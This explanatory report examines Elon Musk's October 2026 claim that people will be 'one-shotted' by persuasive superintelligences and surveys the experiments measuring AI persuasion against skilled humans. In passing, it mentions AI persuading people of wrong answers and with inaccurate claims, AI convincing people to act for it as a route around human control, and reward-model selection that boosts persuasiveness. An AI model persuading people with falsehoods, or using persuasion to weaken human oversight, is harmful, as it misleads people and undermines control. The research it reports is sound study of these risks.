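# Elon Musk's October 2026 claim about "super persuasive super intelligences" and the research on how persuasive AI is

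## What Musk wrote and how persuasion is measured

On 19 October 2026 Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and founder of the AI company xAI, wrote on X, the social network he owns, that "so many people are going to get one-shotted by super persuasive super intelligences". He added, "I might be one of them." "One-shotted" is video game slang for "defeated with a single hit". Here it means that one encounter with an AI overturns a person's beliefs or behaviour.

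Musk's post is about AI persuasion. Persuading someone means changing what they believe, want or do by communicating with them, and for several years researchers have run experiments in which a language model (an AI system trained on text that can hold a conversation) does the communicating. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two reasons to care how persuasive these systems are. Persuasive AI could threaten elections and democratic institutions. It could also threaten human control of AI, because a system that cannot yet act in the world on its own could convince people to act for it. Researchers quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026) add that highly persuasive AI might concentrate influence among those who already have it or, if it became cheap, might help small charities and people who go to court without a lawyer. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a prediction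 similar to Musk's in 2023, when he said AI would reach "superhuman persuasion", meaning persuasion clearly better than the best humans achieve.

### The post and how people read it

Musk posted at 06:35 UTC on 19 October (23:35 on 18 October in California). The copy Tadepalli embedded in his blog on 17 November shows 8.44 million views, 81,600 likes, 5,060 reposts and 6,270 replies.

Musk does not seem to have been replying to anyone or quoting another post. An embedded copy of a reply normally opens with the other person's username, and a copy of a quoting post normally ends with a link to what it quotes. Tadepalli's copy has neither, and nor does the one Mark put on his blog the same day in *Elon Musk says many people are going to get one-shotted* (2026). Something Musk had read may still have prompted the post, and AI risk was in the news. *Люди могут быть "повержены" искусственным интеллектом,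 считает Маск* (2026), from the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, presents the post alongside a call by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, to slow the development of more powerful models for safety's sake. Musk and Altman had both agreed with Amodei.

Musk's post is twenty words long. As EconoTimes noted in *Elon Musk Says Many Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super Intelligences* (2026), he did not define "one-shotted", gave no example of anyone it had happened to, and did not explicitly say that the intelligences are AI. He also gave no date, so nobody can ever show that the forecast has failed, because its defenders can always say that such systems have not arrived yet.

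Musk also offered no evidence, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Even He Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super intelligent AI* (2026) notes in its headline. The summary attached to that page describes him as "acknowledging no such capability has been demonstrated", but his post contains no such acknowledgement.

"Superintelligence" usually means an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, but Musk may have used "super intelligences" for AI systems in general, including next year's chatbots. In late September, President Trump had signed an order telling US officials to call AI "superintelligence", as the Chinese technology site Kuai Keji (2026) reported in *马斯克：AI正被“枪指着头”逼着回答问题 未来可能报复人类*. Musk welcomed the change on X, and on 4 October he urged the whole industry to say "SI" instead of "AI". He wrote the post fifteen days later, so he was almost certainly talking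 about AI. His phrase "are going to" doesn't show which sense he meant, because it could refer to the near or the far future.

Experiments on present models are directly relevant to Musk's claim if he meant AI systems in general. If he meant superintelligence in the usual sense, applying the results to his claim requires extrapolating from present models to much more capable ones, and that extrapolation has to be justified.

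The newspaper Kommersant left persuasion out of its report. In *Илон Маск допустил, что способности ИИ превзойдут интеллект большинства людей* (2026), Musk expects AI to surpass the abilities of most people and does not rule out that a neural network will replace him. That would be a claim about competence and jobs. An AI could take over Musk's work without changing anyone's mind, and vice versa.

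### Where "one-shotted" comes from

Epic Games' glossary defines *one-shot* in its original gaming sense as "To defeat or to be defeated in a single hit." Mark, who had to look the word up, gave a fuller definition in which the victim gets "no prolonged fight, no chance to recover". Readers can easily miss the second part, that a one-shotted character does not recover.

The word passed from game characters to people's minds through a joke about ayahuasca, a psychedelic drug. According to Know Your Meme's *Oneshotted By A 6D Mesoamerican Ayahuasca Demon* (2024), an X user called @LandsharkRides joked on 6 March 2023 that very ordinary people take ayahuasca to heal themselves and "basically get oneshotted by it". In the joke, a demon rearranges their brains, and they quit their jobs and leave their partners. During 2024 the joke became a common way to mock technology executives who came back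 from a psychedelic trip with a new life plan. Musk quoted a repost of the joke on 10 December 2024.

People then began applying the word to chatbots. *top warning signs your friends are being oneshotted by ai*, a mostly comic LessWrong essay, uses it for people "being irrevocably changed by an experience" and lists symptoms such as total confidence in the AI and passing off its thoughts as one's own. According to the essay, the change "doesn't always occur in one shot", since the friend may already have been close to it before talking to the chatbot. The slang therefore now also covers changes that don't come from a single encounter. The essay also quotes the writer Dan Brooks, who thinks the person who emerges is likely to be "objectively gigafried but subjectively happier" ("gigafried" is slang for having a thoroughly overwhelmed mind). If Brooks is right, the victims will not complain,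 and asking people whether an AI has one-shotted them is a poor way to find out. Researchers would have to compare them with similar people who never had the conversation.

Musk had used the word about AI before. On 21 August 2025, according to Telecomlive's *Elon Musk’s bizarre prediction for future*, he wrote that AI "is obviously gonna one-shot the human limbic system", the part of the brain that governs emotion. Futurism reported that he also predicted this would raise the birth rate, and added that "we're gonna program it that way". Futurism's writer connected the post with people who become romantically attached to chatbots, and with xAI's own flirtatious avatar, Ani. That forecast was about desire and attachment, while the October 2026 one is about persuasion, a broader subject that has been tested in far more experiments.

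### Five claims in one sentence

Musk's sentence bundles together several claims that could be true or false separately.

1. AI will be extremely strong at persuasion ("super persuasive"). To test this, researchers measure how far people move after talking to an AI, and how far they move after talking to a skilled human about the same thing.
2. One encounter will be enough ("one-shotted"). This takes a large change from a single conversation, and the change has to last. Someone who drifts back to their old view within a week did get up again.
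3. Able people will not be able to resist ("I might be one of them"). Musk runs an AI company and sees the danger coming, and he still counts himself among the possible victims. If he is right, knowledge, intelligence and forewarning should give little protection, and experiments can check whether the people who have them move less.
4. The number affected will be large ("so many people"). That number is a product: how many people an AI reaches, times the share of them who listen, times the share of listeners whose views it overturns.
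5. Persuasive power will grow with intelligence ("super intelligences"). Here the test is whether more capable models persuade better than less capable ones, and whether the gain from each further step stays the same or shrinks.

One of these can easily be true without the others. An AI that shifted a hundred million people by two points each on a policy question might matter in a close vote without having one-shotted anyone. If an AI with a billion users had almost no effect on most of them but overturned the lives of one in ten thousand, it would have one-shotted 100,000 people, yet its average effect in an experiment of ordinary size would look like zero. Neither case requires superintelligence. A finding that AI out-argues expert humans supports the claim about strength, but it is little evidence of how long the effect lasts or how many people will ever have such an argument with an AI.

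The claim that persuasiveness grows with intelligence matters most for a forecast. All measurements so far come from existing models, and extrapolating from them to future systems requires some relation between capability and persuasion.

### From a conversation to a number

Most experiments on AI persuasion follow the same basic design. Participants read a statement, such as "the city should charge cars for entering the centre", and rate their agreement from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each person to one of several conversations. Some chat with an AI instructed to argue for the statement, while a control group chats about a neutral topic such as house plants. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. The control group's ratings show what would have happened without persuasion.

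Random assignment lets researchers treat the result as an effect of the conversation. If participants could choose their own chat, people who were already curious about the proposal might choose the persuader, and they might have changed their minds anyway. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics and every other trait, measured or not, so any difference between them afterwards comes from the conversation and some luck. The control conversation accounts for the small changes in people's ratings that occur even when nobody has argued with them, because they have had time to think or because they put the slider in a slightly different place.

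For example, suppose a study has 1,500 participants in three groups of 500, and one group argues with a human campaigner.

| Conversation | First rating | Second rating | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI argues for the charge | 48 | 60 | +12 |
| Human argues for the charge | 48 | 57 | +9 |
| Control (house plants) | 48 | 50 | +2 |

The AI's persuasive effect is the difference between its group and the control group after the conversations, 60 − 50 = 10 percentage points (pp), where one point is one step on the 0–100 scale. The AI's group rose 12 points, but the control group, which talked about house plants, also rose 2, so only 10 points are attributed to the AI. The human's effect is 57 − 50 = 7 points.

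The table also gives the AI's advantage over the human, 60 − 57 = 3 points, which news reports often confuse with the effect. The effect is the 10 points by which the AI moved people compared with no persuasion, while the advantage is how much more it moved them than a person with the same job did. An AI can have a large effect but no advantage if humans are just as good at the task, or a clear advantage but a small effect if people rarely change their views much on the topic. Tadepalli writes that AI models in a 2026 contest moved people about five points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. Those five points are an advantage, so the AI's full effect was larger if the humans persuaded anyone at all. "Superhuman persuasion" also refers to an advantage, and the claim needs to specify a task and setting, because beating professional canvassers in text chats about policy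 doesn't show that a model can beat a con artist on the telephone.

How far can anyone trust a difference of 3 points? Individual ratings scatter widely. Say their standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, is 25 points. The standard error of a difference between two groups of 500 is then

√(25²/500 + 25²/500) ≈ 1.6 points,

and the usual 95% margin is about twice that, roughly ±3.1. An effect of 10 stands well clear of such a margin. An advantage of 3 does not. The first rating helps here, which is the main reason for collecting it. Most of the scatter comes from people who simply started out at different places, and researchers can subtract that part. If first and second ratings correlate at 0.8, the leftover standard deviation falls from 25 to 15 and the margin shrinks to about ±1.9, so that the 3 points now count as a real difference. Beyond that the only remedy is more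 people, and an expensive one: halving the margin takes four times as many participants. The 2026 contest ran to nearly 20,000 conversations, and comparisons between one persuader and another are the reason experiments get that big.

All these figures are averages, so they are not enough to test Musk's claim. An effect of 10 points could mean that every participant moved by 10 points, or that four out of five did not move while the fifth moved by 50, from 48 to 98. In the second case, one in five participants went from wavering to near-total belief in one chat, and "one-shotted" would be a fair word for them. Telling the two cases apart requires the full distribution of individual changes. If 20% of the AI group moved by more than 40 points and only 1% of the control group did, the AI had a drastic effect on a minority. This would not identify the particular people the AI changed, since no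 one can both have the conversation and not have it, but the share is informative enough.

A participant who starts at 95 on the scale can rise by only 5 points, so an experiment full of people who already agree will make any persuader look weak. Dropouts can bias the result in the other direction. If participants who are annoyed by the AI quit before giving a second rating, the people who remain will mostly be those it was winning over, so careful researchers report how many left each group. Participants have also agreed to take part, usually for payment. The experiment therefore measures the effect on attentive people, which is one reason why multiplying that effect by the number of phone owners gives no sensible estimate of Musk's "so many".

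A rating also measures only a self-reported attitude. Musk's slang covers behaviour too (the original joke was about people quitting their jobs), and a person can move a slider from 48 to 60 without doing anything differently the next day. Some researchers therefore also measure an action that takes some effort or money, such as signing a petition or giving away part of the payment for taking part. Suppose that in the invented study 30% of the AI group sign a petition for the charge, against 26% of the control group. That is an effect of 4 percentage points on action. The 10 points on the rating scale are how far the average person moved, whereas these 4 points mean four more signers in every hundred people. Neither figure can be converted into the other, so a reader who sees "a 5-point effect" needs to know which kind it is.

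None of these numbers distinguishes persuasion from manipulation, which is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses rather than by giving them reasons they can inspect. If one version of the AI in the example cited accurate traffic figures from cities that already charge drivers, and another made its figures up, both groups could still end at 60, an effect of 10 points. To find the difference, researchers have to read the transcripts and check what the AI told people against the facts. They can also tell participants afterwards how the AI influenced them and see whether they keep their new opinion.

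The word "one-shotted" strongly suggests manipulation, since people do not usually say it of someone who has heard a good argument. But a chatbot could also overturn a firmly held false belief in ten minutes by showing someone accurate evidence they had never seen. An experiment that records only ratings would not distinguish that person from the victim of a fraud.

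## AI against skilled human persuaders

The most direct test of "super persuasive" is to have AI and skilled humans argue the same case to similar people and see who persuades them more. Researchers have run such comparisons since the early 2020s, and up to 2025 they usually found AI and humans about equally persuasive. In 2026, AI was clearly more persuasive than world championship debaters and professional canvassers, though only in text conversations with strangers who had agreed to take part.

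### Up to 2025: about level

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that compared language models with human persuaders. It put their results on one scale using Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two groups divided by the standard deviation of individual results. The pooled g was 0.02 in AI's favour, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, as in the invented study of the city charge, AI's lead is half a point, or 2.3 points at the top of the interval.

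That result is out of date. Hölbling and colleagues searched for studies only up to May 2025, and three of the seven studies used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, OpenAI models from before GPT-4. In seven of the twelve comparisons, participants read a single piece of text instead of having a conversation. The results also varied between studies by more than chance would explain, so the tie is an average of cases where AI did better and cases where it did worse.

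Tadepalli attributes most of that variation to the model, the topic and whether the AI was holding a conversation, and says this is why newer studies, which use better models in live conversation, find AI ahead. He may be right about conversation. But in the analysis he relies on, by Hölbling and colleagues, GPT-3 comes out more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that better models explain the newer results. The analysis also fits five coefficients to only twelve data points, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may overfit.

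A few older comparisons did use skilled humans. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, GPT-4's messages on divisive US political issues were about as persuasive as those by professional persuasion experts, and more persuasive on some issues. *This House Debates AI* describes 100 formal debates between Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 20 experienced human debaters. Five raters judged each debate. The model won 51.2% of them and came sixth of 21 on average score. However, the raters were judging who debated better, which doesn't measure whether the debates changed their own minds.

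In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring persuasion in conversation. They had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant defended an assigned side against GPT-4 or another participant, and some opponents could see the participant's age, gender, politics and a few other details. When GPT-4 had those details, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 1.81 times as high as when the opponent was an ordinary human. So when one of the two persuaded more, it was GPT-4 about 64% of the time (1.81 ÷ 2.81). Without the details, GPT-4's lead was small enough to be due to chance.

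The experiment was too small to settle whether the personal details helped GPT-4. In September 2026 the researchers corrected a calculation error, and according to Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) the difference between GPT-4 with the details and GPT-4 without them is not statistically significant (P = 0.07). The researchers had also told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, and the humans wrote more. In light of later results, that limit looks like a serious handicap.

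Salvi's human debaters were ordinary participants, but another experiment from this period gave the human persuaders an incentive to win. Participants took an online quiz for a reward while a persuader in a chat window argued for one of the answers, which was sometimes wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, shifted scores more than the human persuaders did, both when it argued for correct answers and when it argued for wrong ones. People who took the quiz alone got 70% right. When the persuader argued for correct answers, the score rose to 78% with a human and 82% with Claude. When the persuader argued for wrong answers, it fell to 62% with a human and 55% with Claude.

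That advantage shrank as the quiz went on. On the first question, people followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed a human, and the gap narrowed by about a point with each further question. The human persuaders did not become less persuasive. People who had confidently seen through one of Claude's false arguments followed its advice 61% of the time afterwards, down from 73%. A second model, DeepSeek v3, had no clear overall lead over the humans. So by the time of the study, a model could beat motivated amateurs, but people could also learn to distrust it within ten questions.

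### The 2026 contest

None of this showed how good models would fare against prepared experts in live conversation, with real money at stake. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the study Tadepalli cites, tested this. Published in June 2026 and revised in November, it reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. The researchers preregistered all four, filing their plans before collecting any data, so they could not quietly choose the most striking analysis afterwards.

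Three of the experiments were about policy, and the fourth was about giving to charity. The policy experiments used the usual design of random assignment, a neutral control chat, and ratings before and after. Participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and each discussed one of ten positions on UK policy. The two sides took turns typing, and participants could leave after the second turn, but the typical conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes. Nobody told participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

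Across the four experiments, the researchers tested six models as persuaders: Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6 from Anthropic, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, and Grok 4.20 from Musk's company xAI. Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive. For the policy conversations, the researchers told every model to persuade by providing information, because earlier work had found that this changes attitudes most.

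The human persuaders came from four groups. The random laypeople were ordinary Prolific users, while the selected laypeople had qualified through a four-round online persuasion tournament. The elite debaters had competed at world championship level. The professional canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations with the public over their careers.

The experts competed for cash bonuses of £1,000, and the canvassers were also paid £140 an hour. The canvassers received the issues a week in advance. The debaters chose their issues, researched them, and each held about five practice conversations with real participants. Many persuaders had several conversations in a row, but they did not get worse, so tiredness doesn't explain the results.

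| Human persuaders | Their effect (pp) | AI's lead over them (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The two numbers in each row add up to about 13, which is the AI's own effect. AI moved the average participant more than one and a half times as far as the debaters did, and well over twice as far as random laypeople did.

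The AI's 4.6-point lead over the debaters in the table comes from pooling all three policy experiments. The lead grows to 6.0 points if the debaters are compared only with the AI in their own experiment. That comparison is cleaner because people in that experiment were randomly assigned to talk to the AI or a debater.

Skill does help humans persuade, since the debaters moved people nearly twice as far as random laypeople. The canvassers did no better than the tournament winners, though the 95% interval around the canvassers' effect, 5.4 to 8.5 points, is too wide to rank the three skilled groups with confidence. Canvassers also normally raise money rather than type messages about government policy. But AI still beat them in the fourth experiment, where they raised money for a charity their firm had worked with for years.

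In 71% of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the other person's values, or listening and open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones where the human led with information, and the AI outperformed them by 6.0 points. Trying to match the AI fact for fact therefore probably doesn't explain why the humans lost.

In the first two experiments, slightly more people quit before the final rating when their persuader was human, which could have made the AI look more persuasive than it was. As a deliberately pessimistic check, Hackenburg and colleagues removed the most favourable AI results until both sides had lost the same share of people, and the AI was still more persuasive.

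The chat interface may explain some of the gap between the AI and the humans. To keep the humans from pasting in AI-written text, the researchers disabled copying and pasting. Humans also could not type while they waited for a reply, so they had to compose every message on the spot. A campaign worker who texts voters can paste in prepared answers. Nobody ran the contest with pasting allowed, so it is hard to say how much this mattered. A debater took about a minute and a half to send some 54 words, while the AI sent nearly 300 almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' speed and length, coached debaters were as persuasive as the AI.

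### Coaching, and the best individuals

In the first experiment, the debaters had practised, but nobody had told them how persuasive they were. People rarely get good at anything without such feedback. A debater who wins over tournament judges may never learn that some of their habits put off strangers on Prolific.

For the second experiment, the researchers therefore gave 43 debaters a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results, and see what the AI would have written at key moments in their conversations. When they tried to persuade real participants again, they lost to the AI by 4.1 points.

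That gap is about two points smaller than the 6.0-point gap in the first experiment, but coaching may not be the reason. The researchers compared coached debaters with uncoached debaters from the earlier experiment instead of assigning coaching at random. By the second experiment, the debaters had also had more conversations, and those who took part may have been more motivated. Still, these were unusually talented debaters with money to win, and they remained less persuasive than the AI even after studying its moves. Longer training might help more, but nobody has tried it.

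An average can also hide a star. If one debater in fifty were better than the AI, the group's average would barely show it. Finding such a person is difficult, because 56 debaters shared 1,030 conversations, or about 18 each. Suppose that individual results scatter by 15 points once the first rating is taken into account, as in the invented study. An average over 18 conversations then has a standard error of

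15 / √18 ≈ 3.5 points,

so a debater of ordinary skill could easily land several points too high by luck and look like a match for the AI.

Hackenburg and colleagues dealt with this by estimating how much persuaders within each group differ in skill once luck is taken out. The standard deviation, pooled over the groups, was only 0.7 points. They could not detect any differences among the debaters, so they used the pooled figure as a cautious substitute. None of the 318 individual estimates from the first two experiments, with coached debaters counted as a separate group, exceeded the AI's. On these numbers, a debater two standard deviations above average would gain 1.4 points, far less than the 6-point gap.

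This is a marked change from the Llama debates, where a quarter of the humans finished ahead of the model. It does not prove that no human could win, because a bell curve fitted to 56 debaters is a poor guide to the ability of a one-in-a-million persuader, who may have gone into sales or preaching instead of debating.

### Better than experts at what?

Tadepalli says the best AIs beat "the best humans we can find", who were debaters and canvassers. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better. A politician's job includes changing the minds of people who don't want to listen, and a good salesperson's earnings provide feedback on every attempt. Neither politicians nor salespeople have faced the AI under these conditions.

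The persuaders and participants were also strangers to each other. In ordinary life, much persuasion comes from people we already trust, such as a friend, a doctor or a colleague. An AI that beats a stranger by five points might well lose to a close relative. It might also become something like a trusted friend to a person who talks to it daily, but a single chat with an unknown partner doesn't test either possibility.

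So far, the result has been shown only for text. The contest might be closer in speech, because an AI speaking aloud cannot deliver 300 words in a second. Humans could also use their voice and face, but this is a weaker reason to expect a closer contest. In the evidence that Hackenburg and colleagues cite, video has only a small advantage over text in political messaging, and careful listening over video did not make people more persuasive.

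The participants were volunteers paid about £12 an hour. The AI's lead appeared in people's first session, so it doesn't depend on repeat participants who had got used to the format. But all the participants had agreed to talk, unlike most people who receive an unsolicited political message.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) gives these restrictions so much weight that he reaches a very different overall conclusion. He sorts persuasive ability into four levels: the median human, the median professional at their own job, the best humans (he suggests Bill Clinton in person or Henry Kissinger in a negotiation), and "genuinely superhuman", meaning clearly better than the best humans in several important respects. He places present AI between the median human and the median professional, two levels short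 of what Musk seems to have in mind.

Linch's low overall grade is consistent with the contest result because he is grading a much broader subject, which includes sales, diplomacy, mass persuasion, building relationships and inventing new religions. He accepts that AI beats experts at the narrow task. His grade rests on how little AI persuasion he sees in the world, which he calls a "gestalt impression" and trusts more than the experiments. That impression is weak evidence for a precise grade, but it is enough to show that a win in a 14-minute text chat doesn't automatically carry over to other kinds of persuasion. Linch also thinks the experiments may understate what AI can do, because practical limits and ethics rules, which wouldn't constrain a fraudster, keep researchers from getting the most persuasive behaviour out of the models.

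The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, funded the contest. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) states that AI can outperform human experts at changing people's views "in short text conversations", which is about as strong a claim as the evidence allows. "Superhuman persuasion" is a fair description in that setting, with the reservation about rare individuals. Import AI called the results "definitive", which is not much of an exaggeration for the same setting.

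Musk's "super persuasive" means something stronger, because the victims he describes do not recover. If participants start out at 50 on average, a persuader whom nobody could resist would move them all to 100, an effect of 50 points. The AI's effect was about 13 points, roughly a quarter of that, and most of it had faded when the researchers asked again months later. The debaters beat random laypeople by 3.6 points, and the AI beat the debaters by 4.6, or 6.0 on the cleaner comparison. The AI's lead over champion debaters is therefore roughly similar to their lead over laypeople, and people regularly talk to champion debaters without suffering the harm Musk describes.

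Tom Stafford, a psychologist at the University of Sheffield, finds the way the AI won reassuring. In a reply that Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026) quotes, he argues that an AI which persuades by producing more facts "isn't some sinister magic", and that the need for evidence limits what it can talk anyone into. That limit is weaker if the evidence can be false, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as accurate ones, and that participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. Stafford's other argument is stronger. He says people are sceptical by habit and can decide whether to open themselves to persuasion, whereas everyone in the contest had already decided to.

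## What makes a model persuasive

Stafford says the AI won simply because it produces more facts. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this explanation within the contest itself. They think the AI persuades people by quickly giving them many checkable claims. It answers each message almost at once with nearly 300 words, including about six of these claims, for example what a policy cost or what happened when another country tried it. After six or seven exchanges, the participant has read about 37 such claims, and the number of claims in a conversation predicts how much people change their views.

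*Throughput* is how much text a persuader produces in a given time. *Claim density* is how many fact-checkable claims, true or false, the persuader makes in a conversation. High throughput makes high claim density possible, but a person typing doesn't reach high levels of either.

### Slowing the AI down

In the second experiment, the AI lost its lead when it was slowed to type like a human. It had to wait about 92 seconds before each reply and keep its replies to about 50 words. This supports the idea that the AI owes its lead to throughput.

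The wait was easy to impose, but models follow instructions about length only loosely, so the researchers adjusted the instruction every day. If E is the average length they wanted, M the average so far and p the share of the planned conversations already finished, the next instruction asked for

(E − pM) / (1 − p) words.

Suppose they wanted an average of 51 words, and the model had averaged 60 over the first 40% of the conversations. The next instruction would ask for (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words. If the model complied from then on, the final average would be 51, but in practice it was 55.

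| Persuader | Words per reply | Wait (seconds) | Claims per conversation | Lead over coached debaters (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI at full speed | 294 | under 1 | about 37 | 4.1 |
| AI at human speed | 55 | 92 | about 12 | 0.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | about 5 | – |

The 95% interval around the 0.0 in the table runs from −1.7 to 1.6 points, so either side could have a small lead. Conversations with the slowed AI had about as many turns as those with the fast one (6.4 against 6.5), so shorter conversations don't explain the loss.

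The slowed AI still moved people by about 10 points in these experiments, compared with about 14 for the fast AI. Speed and length explain why the AI beat the debaters, but most of its effect remained without them.

Participants also rated their partners afterwards. The slowed AI scored about 12 points lower than the fast AI, on scales from 0 to 100, for both the strength of its arguments and how much people had learned. It scored only six or seven points lower for making people feel understood and for being enjoyable to talk to, and people found it more human. These ratings suggest that the fast AI's advantage came more from its arguments and information than from its charm.

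One weakness of this test is that it changed speed and length together. It didn't include an AI that sent 294 words after a 92-second wait. Such an AI might have done as well as the fast one, which would mean that only length matters.

### Counting the claims

The researchers also compared 13 groups of conversations from the first two experiments, covering the different kinds of human persuader and the different versions of the AI. They plotted each group's persuasive effect against its average number of claims, and a straight line through the points accounts for 89% of the variation between groups (R² = 0.89). They counted claims on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling goes with roughly the same gain, so the fortieth claim adds far less than the fourth. Individual people vary much more than group averages, so the number of claims a person read would not predict their change of mind as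 well.

Once the researchers controlled for the number of claims, they could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI. The number of claims was also more closely linked to persuasion than the number of words, so length alone probably doesn't explain the AI's advantage. The AI used fewer intensifying words than the humans did, so it didn't persuade better by sounding more certain.

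The slowed AI doesn't fully fit this account. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to a debater's conversation, a 54% increase, which implies that debaters went from about three claims to between four and five. The slowed AI made about 12 claims and persuaded no better than they did. Yet the AI gained 4.2 points by going from 12 claims to 37, a proportional increase only slightly bigger than the one from the debaters' count to 12. So the debaters either got more out of each claim or persuaded partly by other means. Claim density explains much of the AI's advantage, but adding claims doesn't increase persuasion at a fixed rate.

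Hackenburg and colleagues also leave open why making more claims should be more persuasive, but they give three possible explanations. Each claim might persuade the listener a little more. Or most claims might have no effect on a given listener, but a longer list is more likely to include one that convinces them. Or people might take a long list as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing the individual claims.

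These explanations have different implications for Musk's forecast. If only one claim persuades the listener and the rest have little effect, an AI that knew in advance which one to use could persuade in a single sentence, which is fairly close to a one-shot. Giving a model information about the listener should then make it much more persuasive, and an earlier and much larger study tested whether it does.

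### Size, training, instructions and personal details

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The experiments followed the usual design, with conversations averaging nine minutes, but unlike most such studies, they separately varied the factors that might make a model persuasive.

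| What changed | Gain (pp) | Effect without the change (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's first training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o with different post-training | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| The same, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| An instruction to give information | 2.3 | 8.3 |
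| Personal details about the listener | 0.4 | 8.5 |

The first row shows the effect of model size, measured by the computing power used in a model's first, general training. The 17 models compared spanned four orders of magnitude. Among open models that the researchers had given identical chat training, size clearly helped, adding 1.8 points for every tenfold increase. Among commercial models, any benefit was unclear (0.3 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9). GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 were probably several times larger than GPT-4o, yet the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than either.

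The likely reason is post-training, which shapes how a model behaves after its general training. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o were apparently the same size but had different post-training, and the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive in a direct comparison. That is more than the study's trend line predicts from making a model a hundred times larger, although a prediction so far beyond the tested models is uncertain.

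The researchers also tried two kinds of post-training for persuasion. In one, a model learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, which made no detectable difference. In the other, they trained a "reward model" on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At every turn the persuader wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. With this method, Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, was at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Someone who wants a persuasive AI therefore doesn't need a frontier laboratory, which makes safeguards on commercial models less useful.

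A smaller experiment from October 2026 found almost the opposite about imitation. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained another version of Llama 3.1 8B in three stages. It learned first from conspiracy websites (to stop it refusing requests), then from persuasive arguments, and finally from pairs of arguments in which one had persuaded people more than the other. The researchers had 835 Americans read texts by the model at each stage. Training it to imitate persuasive arguments increased its persuasive effect by 0.30 standard deviations, while the last stage had no detectable further effect.

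The two results may conflict less than they seem to. A model fresh from conspiracy websites has a lot of room to improve, whereas the models in the *Levers* study had already learned to hold a normal conversation. The last stage also reused the arguments from the stage before it, so the model had little new to learn. But Dalmiere and colleagues' result is weak evidence about training in general, because they did not preregister their experiment and their texts by GPT-4 persuaded no better than neutral text, which disagrees with most other studies.

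In the *Levers* study, instructions made almost as much difference as the better kinds of training. The researchers randomly assigned each conversation one of eight instructions. The plain one told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Others told it to tell stories, to connect the policy with the listener's moral values ("moral reframing"), or to draw out the listener's views before arguing ("deep canvassing"). Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the plain instruction, at least with these models. If AI persuaded mainly by exploiting people's psychology, the instructions based on psychology should have done better.

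Personal details helped least. The researchers tried giving the model the listener's initial rating and reasons, training it on conversations that included age, politics and other details, and using a reward model to choose replies suited to the listener. These methods added 0.43 points on average and never more than one. Salvi and colleagues had found a much larger apparent benefit, but their experiment was far smaller and the result could have been due to chance.

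This is evidence against the idea that most people would change their minds if they heard the one argument that suits them. If that were true, a model that knew a person's politics and stated reasons should have found that argument more often. The right argument could still depend on something that questionnaires don't cover.

### How much the claim count explains

The *Levers* study also gives better evidence that claims cause persuasion. In the contest, persuaders chose how many claims to make, so those who made many may have been more persuasive for other reasons. In the *Levers* study, the researchers randomly assigned instructions to the models, and instructions that produced more claims also produced more persuasion. Each extra claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that claim density explains 44% of the differences in persuasion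 between their experimental conditions, and 75% among commercial models.

That leaves much unexplained. The reward model, for instance, made open models 2.3 points more persuasive but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims would account for about a third of a point. So the reward model probably improved replies in other ways too, though the study doesn't identify how.

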